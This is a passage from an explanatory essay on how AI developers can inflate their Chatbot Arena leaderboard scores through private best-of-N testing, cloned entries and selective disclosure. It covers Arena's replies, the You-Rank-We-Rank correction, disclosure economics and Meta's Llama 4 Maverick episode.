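For the other trial, they entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some of Cohere's internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. If these scores had intervals about as wide as those of the smaller model, two equally strong variants would finish that far apart only about once in 80 trials, so the difference was probably real. But one pair is very little evidence of how widely variants usually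 differ.

### Arena's reply

In a published point-by-point reply, Arena objected that the simulation had nothing to do with its leaderboard, because the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and the spread determined the result. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. The objection is sound. The simulation shows that the best score rises with the number of variants, which the formula already implies, but its 100 points don't measure anything on Arena.

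Arena also said that the two identical copies had scored within the expected margin of error. Its figures, 1069 plus or minus 27 and 1054 plus or minus about 20, differ slightly from the researchers'. The intervals overlap, as Arena points out, and the result was ordinary. With intervals as wide as those in the paper, identical copies would finish at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, and the average gap would be about 12 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because ordinary error is enough for best-of-N selection to inflate scores. A developer that always published the higher of two such scores would overstate its model's score by about 6 points on average.

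Arena ran its own simulation to measure the effect, using real battles to set the starting values. The simulated variants were identical, so any gain from testing more of them came from chance. Testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, and this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

Singh and colleagues make a similar calculation in their appendix and get 17.7 points. Most of the disagreement arises because they replace c(N) with the approximation √(2 ln N), which is 2.80 for 50 variants, while the exact multiplier is 2.25. With the exact value, their own noise estimate of 6.3 points gives a gain of about 14, and the two estimates of the effect of luck then differ by only 3 points. The same approximation raises their estimate for 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points to about 56 points, while the exact formula gives 47.

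Arena defended its policy as fair, saying that everyone could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that the policy was secret, pointing to the rules it had published in March 2024.

In the same reply, however, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. The existing rules evidently hadn't made this clear, and a small lab that didn't know it could test several variants couldn't benefit from the option. Even if every lab had known, a company that could afford to train ten variants and pick the best would have had an advantage over a university group with only one model.

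Arena's most important argument is that selection is useful. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the team described private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that users like best. *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same point statistically, separating real differences between variants from random error in their scores and arguing that only the error causes bias. If one variant really is better, helping the developer find it is part of a benchmark's job.

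### How much is luck and how much is skill

Suppose a developer has ten variants whose true scores average 1500, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each receives about 1,200 votes, so the noise is 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. Multiplying by 1.54 gives about 28, so the winning variant's expected score is 1528.

The winner is probably both better and luckier than average. Its expected 28-point lead divides in proportion to the variances of true strength (225) and noise (100). True strength therefore accounts for 225/325 of the lead, or about 19 points, and luck for the other 9. If Arena scored the winner on fresh votes alone, the score would on average fall from 1528 to 1519.

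In general, the two parts of the gain are

real gain = c(N) × true spread² / σ

luck = c(N) × noise² / σ.

The table applies these formulas to some other cases. Wherever the variants differ, their true spread is 15 points.

| Variants tested | Votes for each | Gain in measured score | Part due to luck | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identical | 1,200 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 |
| 3 different | 1,200 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
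| 10 different | 1,200 | 27.7 | 8.5 | 19.2 |
| 20 different | 1,200 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| 10 different | 3,000 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 21.3 |

Testing ten identical variants and testing three different ones produce almost the same gain in the measured score. The gain from the identical variants is all luck, while more than two-thirds of the gain from the different ones is real, but nobody could distinguish the two cases by the winning score alone. The table also shows that collecting more votes during private testing lowers the winning score but improves the winning model, because the developer is less likely to pick a variant that was just lucky.

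Arena is right that the real gain from choosing a better variant is not an error in the score, and that new votes remove the part due to luck. Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer can climb the leaderboard by testing more variants, and that much of this advantage will never disappear. They call all of it bias, which is misleading if the leaderboard is meant to measure the released model, but fair if readers take the score as a sign of how good the developer's models usually are.

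Their other simulation illustrates the difference with two competing developers. One developer's variants are weaker on average, but it tests several and enters the best, while its rival enters a single variant without testing. Using the numbers above, suppose the weaker variants average 15 points less and their developer picks the best of ten. On average, its entry will finish about 13 points ahead. After fresh votes it will still be about 4 points ahead, because the released model is slightly better at winning Arena battles. A reader can correctly expect that model to win slightly more votes, but would be wrong to conclude that its developer is better at building models.

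The 19-point gain somewhat overstates the value of access to Arena, because a developer without it would choose a variant using its own tests rather than at random. The real gain from choosing by any test equals c(N) times the true spread times the correlation between the test results and true strength on Arena. In the example, 1,200 votes give a correlation of 0.83. An internal test with a correlation of 0.6 would produce a gain of about 14 points, so private testing on Arena would add only about 5 points. It would add more for a developer whose own tests predict voters' preferences poorly.

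### When the luck wears off

If the platform adds new votes to the old ones, they remove the luck only gradually. Arena said in its reply that it used to announce privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model could therefore enter the public leaderboard with a score based partly or wholly on the votes that had led its developer to choose it.

If Arena pooled the votes from private testing with new ones in the worked example, the 8.5 points of luck would fall to about 3 after 2,000 new votes and about 1 after 10,000. The score would be most inflated on the day it was announced, when the press and potential customers were paying the most attention. They might have moved on to another model by the time the score settled. Arena could avoid this by leaving out the private votes, though the first published score would then have a wider interval or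 arrive later.

As a partial remedy, Arena planned to mark a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had gone through private testing in parallel. The developer in the example tested exactly ten, so its model would not get this label. Neither would the model of a developer that tested three batches of ten in succession, although picking the best of 30 instead of the best of ten would inflate the score further through luck, as well as select a better model.

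### What the remaining points measure

The 19 real points measure skill at winning votes from Arena's visitors. Some of that skill should carry over to other users, but some may come from features that appeal mainly to Arena voters.

Suppose the variants' general usefulness has a standard deviation of 9 points and their special appeal to Arena's voters, which varies independently, has a standard deviation of 12. The total true spread is still 15, because 9² + 12² = 15². Picking the best of ten would yield about 7 points of general usefulness and about 12 of special appeal. Fresh votes would show the full 19-point gain, since they would come from the same kind of voter. If the features that voters like also make a model less useful elsewhere, selection could produce a model that is worse for most purposes.

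These numbers are only an illustration, and the audit doesn't measure the actual split. The closest evidence is the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which Arena data improved a small model's results on Arena-like prompts but not on MMLU. But as Arena points out, that experiment had no human voters. It also tested training on Arena data, which can change a model much more than choosing between finished variants does.

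### Selection across a whole leaderboard

Private testing is a special case of a more general problem, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The top model on a leaderboard has beaten many others and has probably had some luck, even if every developer entered only one variant. Among equally good models, the scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. In one of the paper's examples, two models that tied for first place had only a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of staying there, while the third-place model had a 26.4% chance of leading.

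The paper recommends publishing corrected scores alongside the raw ranking, with a range of plausible ranks for each model. This would help with the listed models, but correcting for private selection also requires knowing how many variants a developer tried and how much their scores varied, which the single score on the public leaderboard doesn't show. Assuming the spread and noise of the worked example, if all 27 of Meta's variants had been candidates for one release, the winner would have gained about 36 points, 11 of them from luck. If Meta had seriously considered only three, the winner would have gained about 15 points, 5 of them from luck.

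## Entering copies of the same model

A developer that tests ten variants in private and publishes one hides nine results. It can get some of the same benefit publicly by entering several copies of one model on the leaderboard under different names. Each copy collects its own votes, so their scores differ by chance, and the developer advertises whichever copy ranks highest. Anyone can see the other copies on the leaderboard, but the developer need not mention them in its announcement.

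Such copies are called clones, a term from voting theory. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a standard test for election methods, dating from 1987, under which adding or removing duplicates of a candidate should not change whether one of the duplicates wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. When each voter names a single favourite, clones usually hurt one another by splitting their supporters' votes. Clones don't split votes on Arena, because each copy has its own head-to-head comparisons. In March 2026 Hays and colleagues showed that clones can help their developer there, and proposed a change to the scoring that would remove most of the benefit.

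### Luck and the field of opponents

Entering a copy of a model gives its developer another chance at a lucky result. It also adds an opponent for every other model.

On a large leaderboard, adding a clone as a new opponent has little effect on the existing models. If every pair of models has the same number of battles, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models in the same order as their total wins. Suppose 300 models have each had 30 battles against every other, or about 9,000 battles per model. For a model that wins about half of them, luck typically moves the total by about 47 wins up or down. A new opponent adds only 30 battles, in which luck typically moves the total by about 3 wins. But the clone has its own total, which luck typically moves by about 47 wins, independently of the original's.

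This reasoning assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes correctly. Using real Arena votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that copies of unrelated models can also shift a model's rank. They know of no platform that guards against this.

The extra draw is easiest to measure when all the models are equally good. If *n* developers enter one model each, every developer has a 1/*n* chance of first place. If one of them enters *k* copies, it owns *k* of the *k* + *n* − 1 entries, so its chance becomes

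*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1).

With ten developers, the chances are as follows.

| Copies entered by one developer | Its chance of first place | Chance for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 36% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 5.3% |

If all ten developers respond by entering three copies, each is back at 10%. No developer has gained, and the ranking is less accurate because 30 entries now share the votes that ten shared before, which makes the random error in each score about 1.7 times as large.

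### When another copy pays

Hays and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that a developer cares only about having a model in first place, either on the full leaderboard or on a narrower one, such as a list of open-weight models. The developer may care about some leaderboards more than others. A model is competitive if both it and the models of rival developers have at least some minimum chance of coming first on leaderboards that matter enough to its developer. They show that, with enough models and enough votes for each pair, the developer of a competitive model gains by entering one more copy of it, whatever the other developers have entered.

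Entering a second copy of a model can improve its chance of winning only if a win is possible but not certain. The theorem requires many models and votes so that the copy disturbs the field only slightly, but it doesn't specify how many are enough. With enough votes, the stronger of two unequal models will almost always lead and the weaker one will no longer be competitive, so the theorem applies mainly to close races.

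The published proof overstates the gain. It assumes that one copy beating the rivals does not make the other more likely to beat them. With ten equal developers, one that entered two copies would then have at least a 19% chance of first place (10% + 10% − 1%), but the formula above gives 18.2%. Both copies face the same rivals, so when the best rivals have bad luck, both copies may beat them, but only one can take first place. The theorem's conclusion probably still holds, because another copy adds some chance of beating the rivals whatever they score.

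### How many places a copy is worth

To estimate the effect in practice, Hays and colleagues simulated Arena's largest leaderboards as of 1 January 2026. They took the published scores as the models' true strengths and generated artificial votes from the Bradley-Terry formula, giving every pair of models the leaderboard's average number of votes. They then added one to five copies of a single model, recorded the best rank any copy reached, and did the same for the other models. These conditions favour Arena's current method, because the votes follow the formula exactly and chance is the only source of error.

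Some models rose seven or more places with one clone. Further clones raised them higher, though each added slightly less than the one before. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where each pair had more votes.

Entering two copies of a model gains more places where scores are close together. With 1,500 votes, luck typically moves a score by about 9 points, so the higher-scoring of two copies will on average score about 5 points too high. That would raise a model five places if neighbouring models were one point apart, and two or three places near the top of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, where the gaps averaged about two points. The strongest and weakest models in the simulation gained the least, partly because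 fewer models had scores close to theirs. The strongest also had less room to rise, since a model already in third place can gain only two places.

The largest gains in rank may therefore be the least valuable. A developer has little to announce if its model moves from 90th place to 82nd, unless that puts it first among small or cheap models. Near the top, entering a clone gains fewer places, but each is worth more to the developer.

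The simulation shows what clones could achieve, but it isn't evidence that any developer has entered them for this purpose. Arena does list similar versions of the same model for ordinary reasons, and users may well want to compare them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 Arena added Claude Opus 5 to four leaderboards at two settings, "high" and "max", which control how much the model reasons before it answers. In September 2025 it listed versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 that ran on an outside host, fal.ai, separately from the one ByteDance ran itself. Two settings of one model are not strictly clones, but if their strengths are nearly equal, the developer still gets an extra chance at a high score. Arena can retire a model when a newer one in the same series arrives, but its rules don't limit how many public models a developer may list.

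### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues doubt that a platform could successfully find and remove clones. Many developers keep their models' files secret, comparing the answers of every pair of models could take too much computing and data, and a developer could alter each copy slightly to escape detection.

Their alternative, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't require the platform to know which models are clones. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and the platform computes the scores as usual. If a model scores above any that its developer ranked higher, the platform lowers its score to the lowest score among those higher-ranked models.

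Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. After the voting, one copy has 1310 points and the other 1290. Because the copies are identical, each was equally likely to get the higher score.

| | A's score | B's score | B's corrected score | Best score without the rule | Best score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is lucky | 1310 | 1290 | 1290 | 1310 | 1310 |
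| B is lucky | 1290 | 1310 | 1290 | 1310 | 1290 |
| Average | 1300 | 1300 | 1290 | 1310 | 1300 |

Without the rule, the developer can always advertise 1310, but with it the best score averages 1300, the same as a single copy. The developer's best corrected score is always A's own score, so adding a third or tenth copy wouldn't help either. Nor can the developer gain by picking the lucky copy beforehand, because nobody can know which one it will be.

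The protection is only approximate because a clone still changes the set of opponents. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing by doing anything other than entering one copy of each distinct model. In their simulation, the average gain from a clone fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by around two places.

The rule can also make the scores of distinct models more accurate. Suppose a developer correctly ranks a model with a true score of 1320 above one with a true score of 1300, but the votes give them scores of 1305 and 1312. The rule lowers the weaker model's score to 1305, which reduces its error from 12 points to 5. If developers rank their models correctly, the rule can never increase the largest error on the leaderboard, but it can increase the error for an individual model. If the better model had scored 1290 through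 bad luck and the weaker one 1300, the rule would have lowered the weaker model's correct score by 10 points. Because the rule only lowers scores, it tends to underrate the weaker models of a developer with many similar models.

On the six simulated leaderboards, the rule reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs of models, often by dozens. Hays and colleagues also scrambled the developers' rankings to imitate ignorance. The rule still gave a more accurate leaderboard than the current method at most levels of scrambling, and did worse only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was close to the number of models.

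### Dishonest and mistaken rankings

A developer may have a reason to misreport its ranking. Suppose its closed model has a true strength of 1410 and its open-weight model has 1400. Neither can win the full leaderboard, but the open-weight model could lead the open-weight category. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first and that model scores 1385 through bad luck, the open-weight model can't score above 1385 either and might lose its category to a rival with 1395. The developer can avoid this risk by ranking the open-weight model first.

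With enough votes, bad luck of this size becomes rare, and a developer loses almost nothing by being honest. But a developer also gains little from entering clones when votes are plentiful, so this guarantee is strongest where the rule is least needed. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a local version, which applies the correction separately within each leaderboard. The closed model isn't on the open-weight list, so its score can't affect the ranking there. An honest ranking is then the best choice for a developer that enters one copy of each model, with any number of votes. The platform would have to define every leaderboard explicitly, for example by price or size, and two models might appear in opposite orders on different lists.

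Honest developers can also misjudge which of their models is stronger. If a developer ranks its weaker model first, the original rule will hold down the stronger one forever, however many votes it wins. Private testing could help developers rank their models correctly, because a developer with three models needs only enough votes to put those three in order. The public scores would still have to use only fresh votes.

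Another version drops the correction once the confidence intervals of two models no longer overlap, so the votes eventually override a mistaken or dishonest ranking. This slightly weakens the protection against clones. If all the intervals together contain the true scores 95% of the time, clones might still benefit whoever enters them in the other 5%.

None of these versions of the rule fully works on a leaderboard that accepts new models every week, as Arena does. A developer could enter a clone, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues describe this attack and leave a defense to future work. A platform can't simply forbid developers to rank new models above old ones, because a new model usually is better. The rule also depends on knowing which entries belong to the same developer, so it wouldn't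 stop a company from entering a copy through a partner.

### Use in practice

No platform appears to have adopted You-Rank-We-Rank. Under its rules in late October 2026, Arena didn't ask developers to rank their models, and its changelog listed no such step between March and then. The example included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public code behind the leaderboards, uses only the names of the two models in each battle and the winner.

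The closest mechanism in use is at ICML, the machine-learning conference where Hays and colleagues presented their paper. Su and Su describe a similar problem in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, in which noisy review scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope that one gets a lucky score. The conference asked authors with several submissions to rank them, and used the rankings to flag papers whose reviews might need a second look. Taking part was optional, and the corrected scores did not replace the reviewers' scores.

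ICML also corrects scores differently. If an author ranks a paper that scored 4 above one that scored 7, ICML gives both the average, 5.5, while You-Rank-We-Rank would give both a 4. Averaging would not stop clones, although it seems gentler. In the two-copy example, both copies would get 1300 whenever B was lucky. The developer's best score would average 1305 overall, so the developer would keep half the gain.

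The conference's experience does suggest that people can judge their own work. In a 2023 pilot study, 1,342 authors ranked their papers, and the papers they ranked first received on average twice as many citations over the next 16 months as those they ranked last. AI developers, who test their models heavily before release, may know at least as much about their own products. But the pilot was anonymous, and a developer would have more reason to distort its ranking if that ranking affected its place on a public leaderboard.

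A platform could reduce the incentive to enter copies, without asking developers for anything, by publishing models in groups when the votes don't show which is better. Hays and colleagues briefly mention this option. A clone's extra 5 points would then rarely move a model into a higher group, whereas a single point can move it up a place in a ranking without ties, like Arena's.

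## What is published and what is withheld

Private testing benefits developers partly because readers see the released model's score but not the scores of the variants its developer dropped. Readers might protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a developer withholds. Economists showed in 1981 that such suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything, but only if buyers know the seller has something to reveal.

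### Why silence can give a seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a merchant selling closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The merchant knows how many apples each box contains and may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a merchant with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. The merchant therefore does best to print the true number, even with no competitors and no prospect of selling to the buyer again.

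If every AI developer had to take the same test once, and everyone knew it, all but the lowest scorer would publish their results, because a developer that withheld its score would look as if it had come last.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't falsify any. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, they assume it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest, much as a developer might after testing ten variants.

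### When nobody knows how many tests there were

Company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would not harm the business. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so they can't tell whether a manager who publishes nothing is withholding bad news or has nothing to publish. This lets managers withhold bad news without revealing that they have it.

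Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a test measures it exactly. Each developer has taken the test with probability *p*. Readers know *p*, but not which developers took the test. They value the model of a silent developer at *t*, the average quality of all the silent developers' models, so a developer that has a score publishes it only if it is above *t*. The silent group consists of untested models, which average 50, and tested models below *t*, which average *t*/2. This gives

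*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)].

| Chance that a developer has taken the test | Score below which it stays silent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

If it is certain that every developer has taken the test, Grossman's result holds again and developers publish every score. But even when 90% of developers have taken the test, almost a quarter of those with a score hide it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a later model in which the bar for publishing falls steadily as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has any information.

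Readers of a leaderboard with private testing are worse off than the investors in Dye's model, who know how common it is for a company to have news. A new model's score might be the only one its developer obtained or the best of 27. The leaderboard shows a score in either case, so readers see no missing result that would make them suspicious. They could discount every new model's score slightly, but this would be unfair to a developer that tested only one variant and cannot prove it.

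### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A leaderboard can mislead even when no scores are withheld. In April 2025, the most prominent score for a new model belonged to a version that wasn't available to the public.

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models for anyone to download, the small Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), promoted Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The experimental version, which Meta's fine print described as "optimized for conversationality", was not the Maverick that people were downloading, and users soon noticed that the two behaved differently. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that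 the company experimented with "all types of custom variants".

Arena responded within three days in a statement reposted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025). It wrote that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the public version and update its rules.

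The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the answers in the battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the public version was ranked separately on the leaderboard, in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that this was behind older competitors such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

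A fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in usefulness between the two versions, since The Decoder points out that the scores of neighbouring models were often very close. Artificial Analysis initially gave Maverick 49 points on its index of general ability, one fewer than GPT-4o. Interconnects preferred the public version, calling it "quite smart" and the Arena version's character "juvenile". The public Maverick may have been a decent model, but the Arena version's score of 1417 was not evidence of that.

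Meta doesn't seem to have broken an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental", though nothing warned readers that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Arena also bears some responsibility. It wrote in its reply to Singh and colleagues a few weeks later that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but it had ranked the experimental Maverick, which Meta had not released.

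The episode also exposes a weakness in the theory of disclosure. Grossman assumes that buyers never miss the small print, but Meta disclosed the important fact where few people looked. Willison, who follows new models closely, told The Verge that the model's second place had really impressed him and that he was "kicking myself for not reading the small print". A later independent survey, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), advises readers to treat the 1417 score as a marketing claim, separate from the test results in Meta's technical documentation.

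In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different models on different tests to raise its scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start a company and, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the interview, spoke bleakly about Meta's AI work in general. But his remark fits what Meta had already disclosed in fine print about Arena, and it suggests that the team did the same on other tests. It doesn't support the separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, firmly denied at the time.

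### How Arena's rules have changed

Arena's rules now cover a case like Maverick's. LMSYS first published a policy in March 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* is a later copy with changes up to mid-2025. The table compares that copy with the plans in Arena's 2025 reply and with two later versions of the policy: Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, and the rules of late October 2026. These two versions are the same on every point in the table.

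| | March 2024 policy, with edits to mid-2025 | Plans in the 2025 reply | April and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives private results | The developer | No change | The developer |
| Limit on variants | Arena's capacity | Arena's capacity | Arena's capacity |
| When a score stops being preliminary | No such label | After 2,000 fresh votes; label used only if more than ten models were in private testing in parallel | After "enough" fresh votes; label used for any privately tested model |
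| Assurance that the tested and released models match | None | None | Written confirmation, for models listed before general release |
| How long the model must stay available | Two weeks | Not mentioned | 30 days |

A developer must give the written confirmation if it wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available. It must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score. Under this rule, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick, give up its launch-day score or sign a false statement.

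If the released model differs from the one it tested, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. By then the developer will already have had its launch publicity. Arena also doesn't explain in its rules how it would detect a mismatch. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare its answers with those on Arena, but outsiders can't inspect a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

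The April rules allowed a developer to change a model's behaviour without retraining it by choosing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. With a system prompt written for Arena, the same model could behave differently there than it does for customers. The October rules no longer mention this option.

Arena's rule on preliminary scores now covers a model even if its developer tested only that one, but it no longer states how many votes are needed to remove the "preliminary" label, so nobody outside Arena can check whether it treats all developers alike. A score based only on fresh votes would typically be off by about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 8 after 2,000. The rules also don't make clear whether votes from private testing still count once the label is removed.

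Arena has also become less specific about the data it shares with the public. In the mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the 2026 rules, Arena says it releases "a fraction of the data collected". The statements may be compatible, since Arena collects much more than votes, but the 2026 rules no longer include the explicit promise to publish all the votes.

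### Should every score be public?

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and not let developers retract scores. They don't object to anonymous testing before a release, which lets the community try models in development. Arena could publish every result and still keep this testing anonymous by listing each variant under a code name and revealing the developer when the finished model comes out.

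Arena already has a similar rule for public models. Once it starts testing one, it does not stop, and it publishes the score whatever it is. For unreleased models, Arena lets the developer withdraw at any time. The developer should learn little by withdrawing early, because Arena shares the results only after it has enough votes. The developer benefits more from being able to see the score and then decide not to release that variant.

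Arena's policy is to publish scores only for models that people can use. The obvious justification is that a score for an unavailable model doesn't help anyone choose one. Arena also presented the policy as a safeguard, writing that it stops developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). If Arena enforces it, the policy does stop a developer from advertising one variant's score while releasing another. But a developer can still report its highest score by releasing the variant that earned it. Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply didn't address this.

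The scores of unreleased variants can also help readers interpret the score of the released one. Suppose two developers each test ten variants, with about 1,200 votes per variant, and each releases one that scored 1528. The first developer's variants differ in strength, while the second's are identical.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 1500 | 1513 |
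| Standard deviation of the scores | 18 | 10 |
| Score of the released model | 1528 | 1528 |
| Its expected true strength | 1519 | 1513 |

The first developer has probably released the better model, although the second's variants are better on average. A reader can't learn either fact from the published score of 1528, even knowing that each developer tested ten variants. Ten scores give only a rough idea of how much the variants differ. New votes will eventually show which released model is stronger, but not how good each developer's other variants were.

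Full publication could embarrass a developer whose experimental variants scored low, or show its rivals which ideas had failed. Dye uses the term "proprietary" for information that can affect a company's future earnings in this way, and a company has a better excuse for withholding it. Developers would probably respond by testing less on Arena and more in house, or with an evaluator that keeps results secret. This would reduce the luck in Arena's scores, because developers would choose their variants before Arena's voters saw them. But Arena's users would lose access to early models, which Willison notes are popular with them, and Arena could lose some of its income from testing.

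### A cap or a count

Singh and colleagues also propose a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time for each developer. Unlike disclosure, this limit doesn't rely on readers to notice or interpret anything. But it doesn't restrict the total number of variants a developer can test. Meta appears to have tested its 27 variants within a single month. Under the limit, if each batch took a week, a developer could still test that many in nine weeks, so the rule would mainly restrain developers who are short of time.

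A cap on the total number of variants for each release would be stricter, but Arena would have to decide which variants belonged to which release. It would also prevent some useful selection, since a developer with ten different variants might have to leave out the one users would have liked best. Singh and colleagues would combine their cap with publication of all the scores.

A milder option is to publish the number of variants tested but not their scores. Willison asked for both to appear in a footnote to any first-place model's entry. Publishing only the number would reveal much less about a developer's research, and Arena already has the records to produce it.

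If readers knew how many variants a developer tested, they could work out the most that luck would add, on average, to the score of the variant it chose. Luck adds the most when the variants are identical. In that case, with 1,200 votes for each variant, it raises the top score by an average of about 8 points among three variants, 15 among ten and 20 among 27. Arena could print this maximum beside a preliminary score.

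Publishing the number of variants tested might also lead developers to release some of the withheld scores. In Milgrom's model, the salesman reveals everything because the buyer can tell that something is missing. If readers knew that a developer had tested ten variants and published one score, the developer would have a reason to publish the other nine if they were also good, and readers would become more suspicious of developers that didn't. Arena would have to confirm the scores, since developers could otherwise invent them. It would also need to put the number of variants next to the published score, because readers who overlooked Meta's fine print would probably overlook a footnote too.

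A count of privately tested variants could still be misread. A large count may reflect careful development, or work on several products at once, as may have happened with Llama 4. The count would also omit variants that a developer rejected using its own tests. Arena could avoid judging which variants belong together by counting every private test a developer ran in the previous three months, but this would make large companies with many products look worse than they deserve.

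If Arena based its public scores only on fresh votes, the count would matter mainly to people who use a high rank to judge a developer, such as investors. They would want to know whether the company had produced a strong model on its first attempt or picked the best of many.

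## Which models are admitted, how often they are shown, and who receives the data

Developers choose which variant of a model to release, but Arena decides which models may enter, how often visitors see each one and when to retire it. These decisions affect how precise a model's score is and determine how many of the visitors' prompts its developer receives. The developer may use those prompts to help a later model score higher.

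### Who may enter

Under Arena's rules of late October 2026, the leaderboard lists only "first-party foundation models that are generally available to the global public". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products can build on, and "first-party" presumably means it comes from the company that made it. The developer must publish the model's files, sell access through a public programming interface (API), offer the model in a public service such as ChatGPT, or put it on Arena shortly before its general release.

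Arena recently added the words "first-party", "foundation" and "global". In April 2026 it required only that a model be generally available to the public. Under an older policy, LMArena preferred first-party models but also accepted services that ran on other companies' models, if they disclosed those models, kept to one version and carried a "third-party" label.

Arena's current wording excludes companies that add their own search tool or instructions to someone else's model. It also excludes models sold in only one country and routers, which send each question to whichever of several models is likely to answer it best. Arena doesn't define its terms, so it is less clear whether a group that further trains an open-weight model would qualify. Vicuna, which topped Arena's first ranking, was a version of Meta's LLaMA that LMSYS had trained on conversations, and on a strict reading it might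 not qualify today.

Arena doesn't explain the new wording in its changelog up to 26 October 2026. The nearest entry is from August, when Arena replaced the scores that two image models had earned on fal.ai with scores from the models' own servers. Arena may have adopted the first-party rule because a host might run a model at different settings from its developer. The rule also makes it harder for a developer to enter a copy of its model through a partner, a tactic that You-Rank-We-Rank can't prevent. But because of the rule, readers can't learn from Arena whether a well-designed product built on a cheap model beats an expensive model on its own. Some of the excluded companies compete with developers that pay Arena, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

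### What a higher sampling rate buys

A model's sampling rate is the share of battles in which it appears. If Arena drew evenly from 40 models, each would appear in 5% of battles, because every battle has two models. Singh and colleagues found much less even rates between January and March 2025. The highest rate that any of a developer's models reached on a single day was 34% each for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

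These are peaks, and the researchers estimated them from about 150 battles a day. In a sample of that size, a model with a true rate of 5% would typically reach about 9% on its best day out of 39. Developers with several models also had more chances at a high peak, so the usual rates were probably closer together than the peaks. But chance can't explain the difference between 34% and 3.3%.

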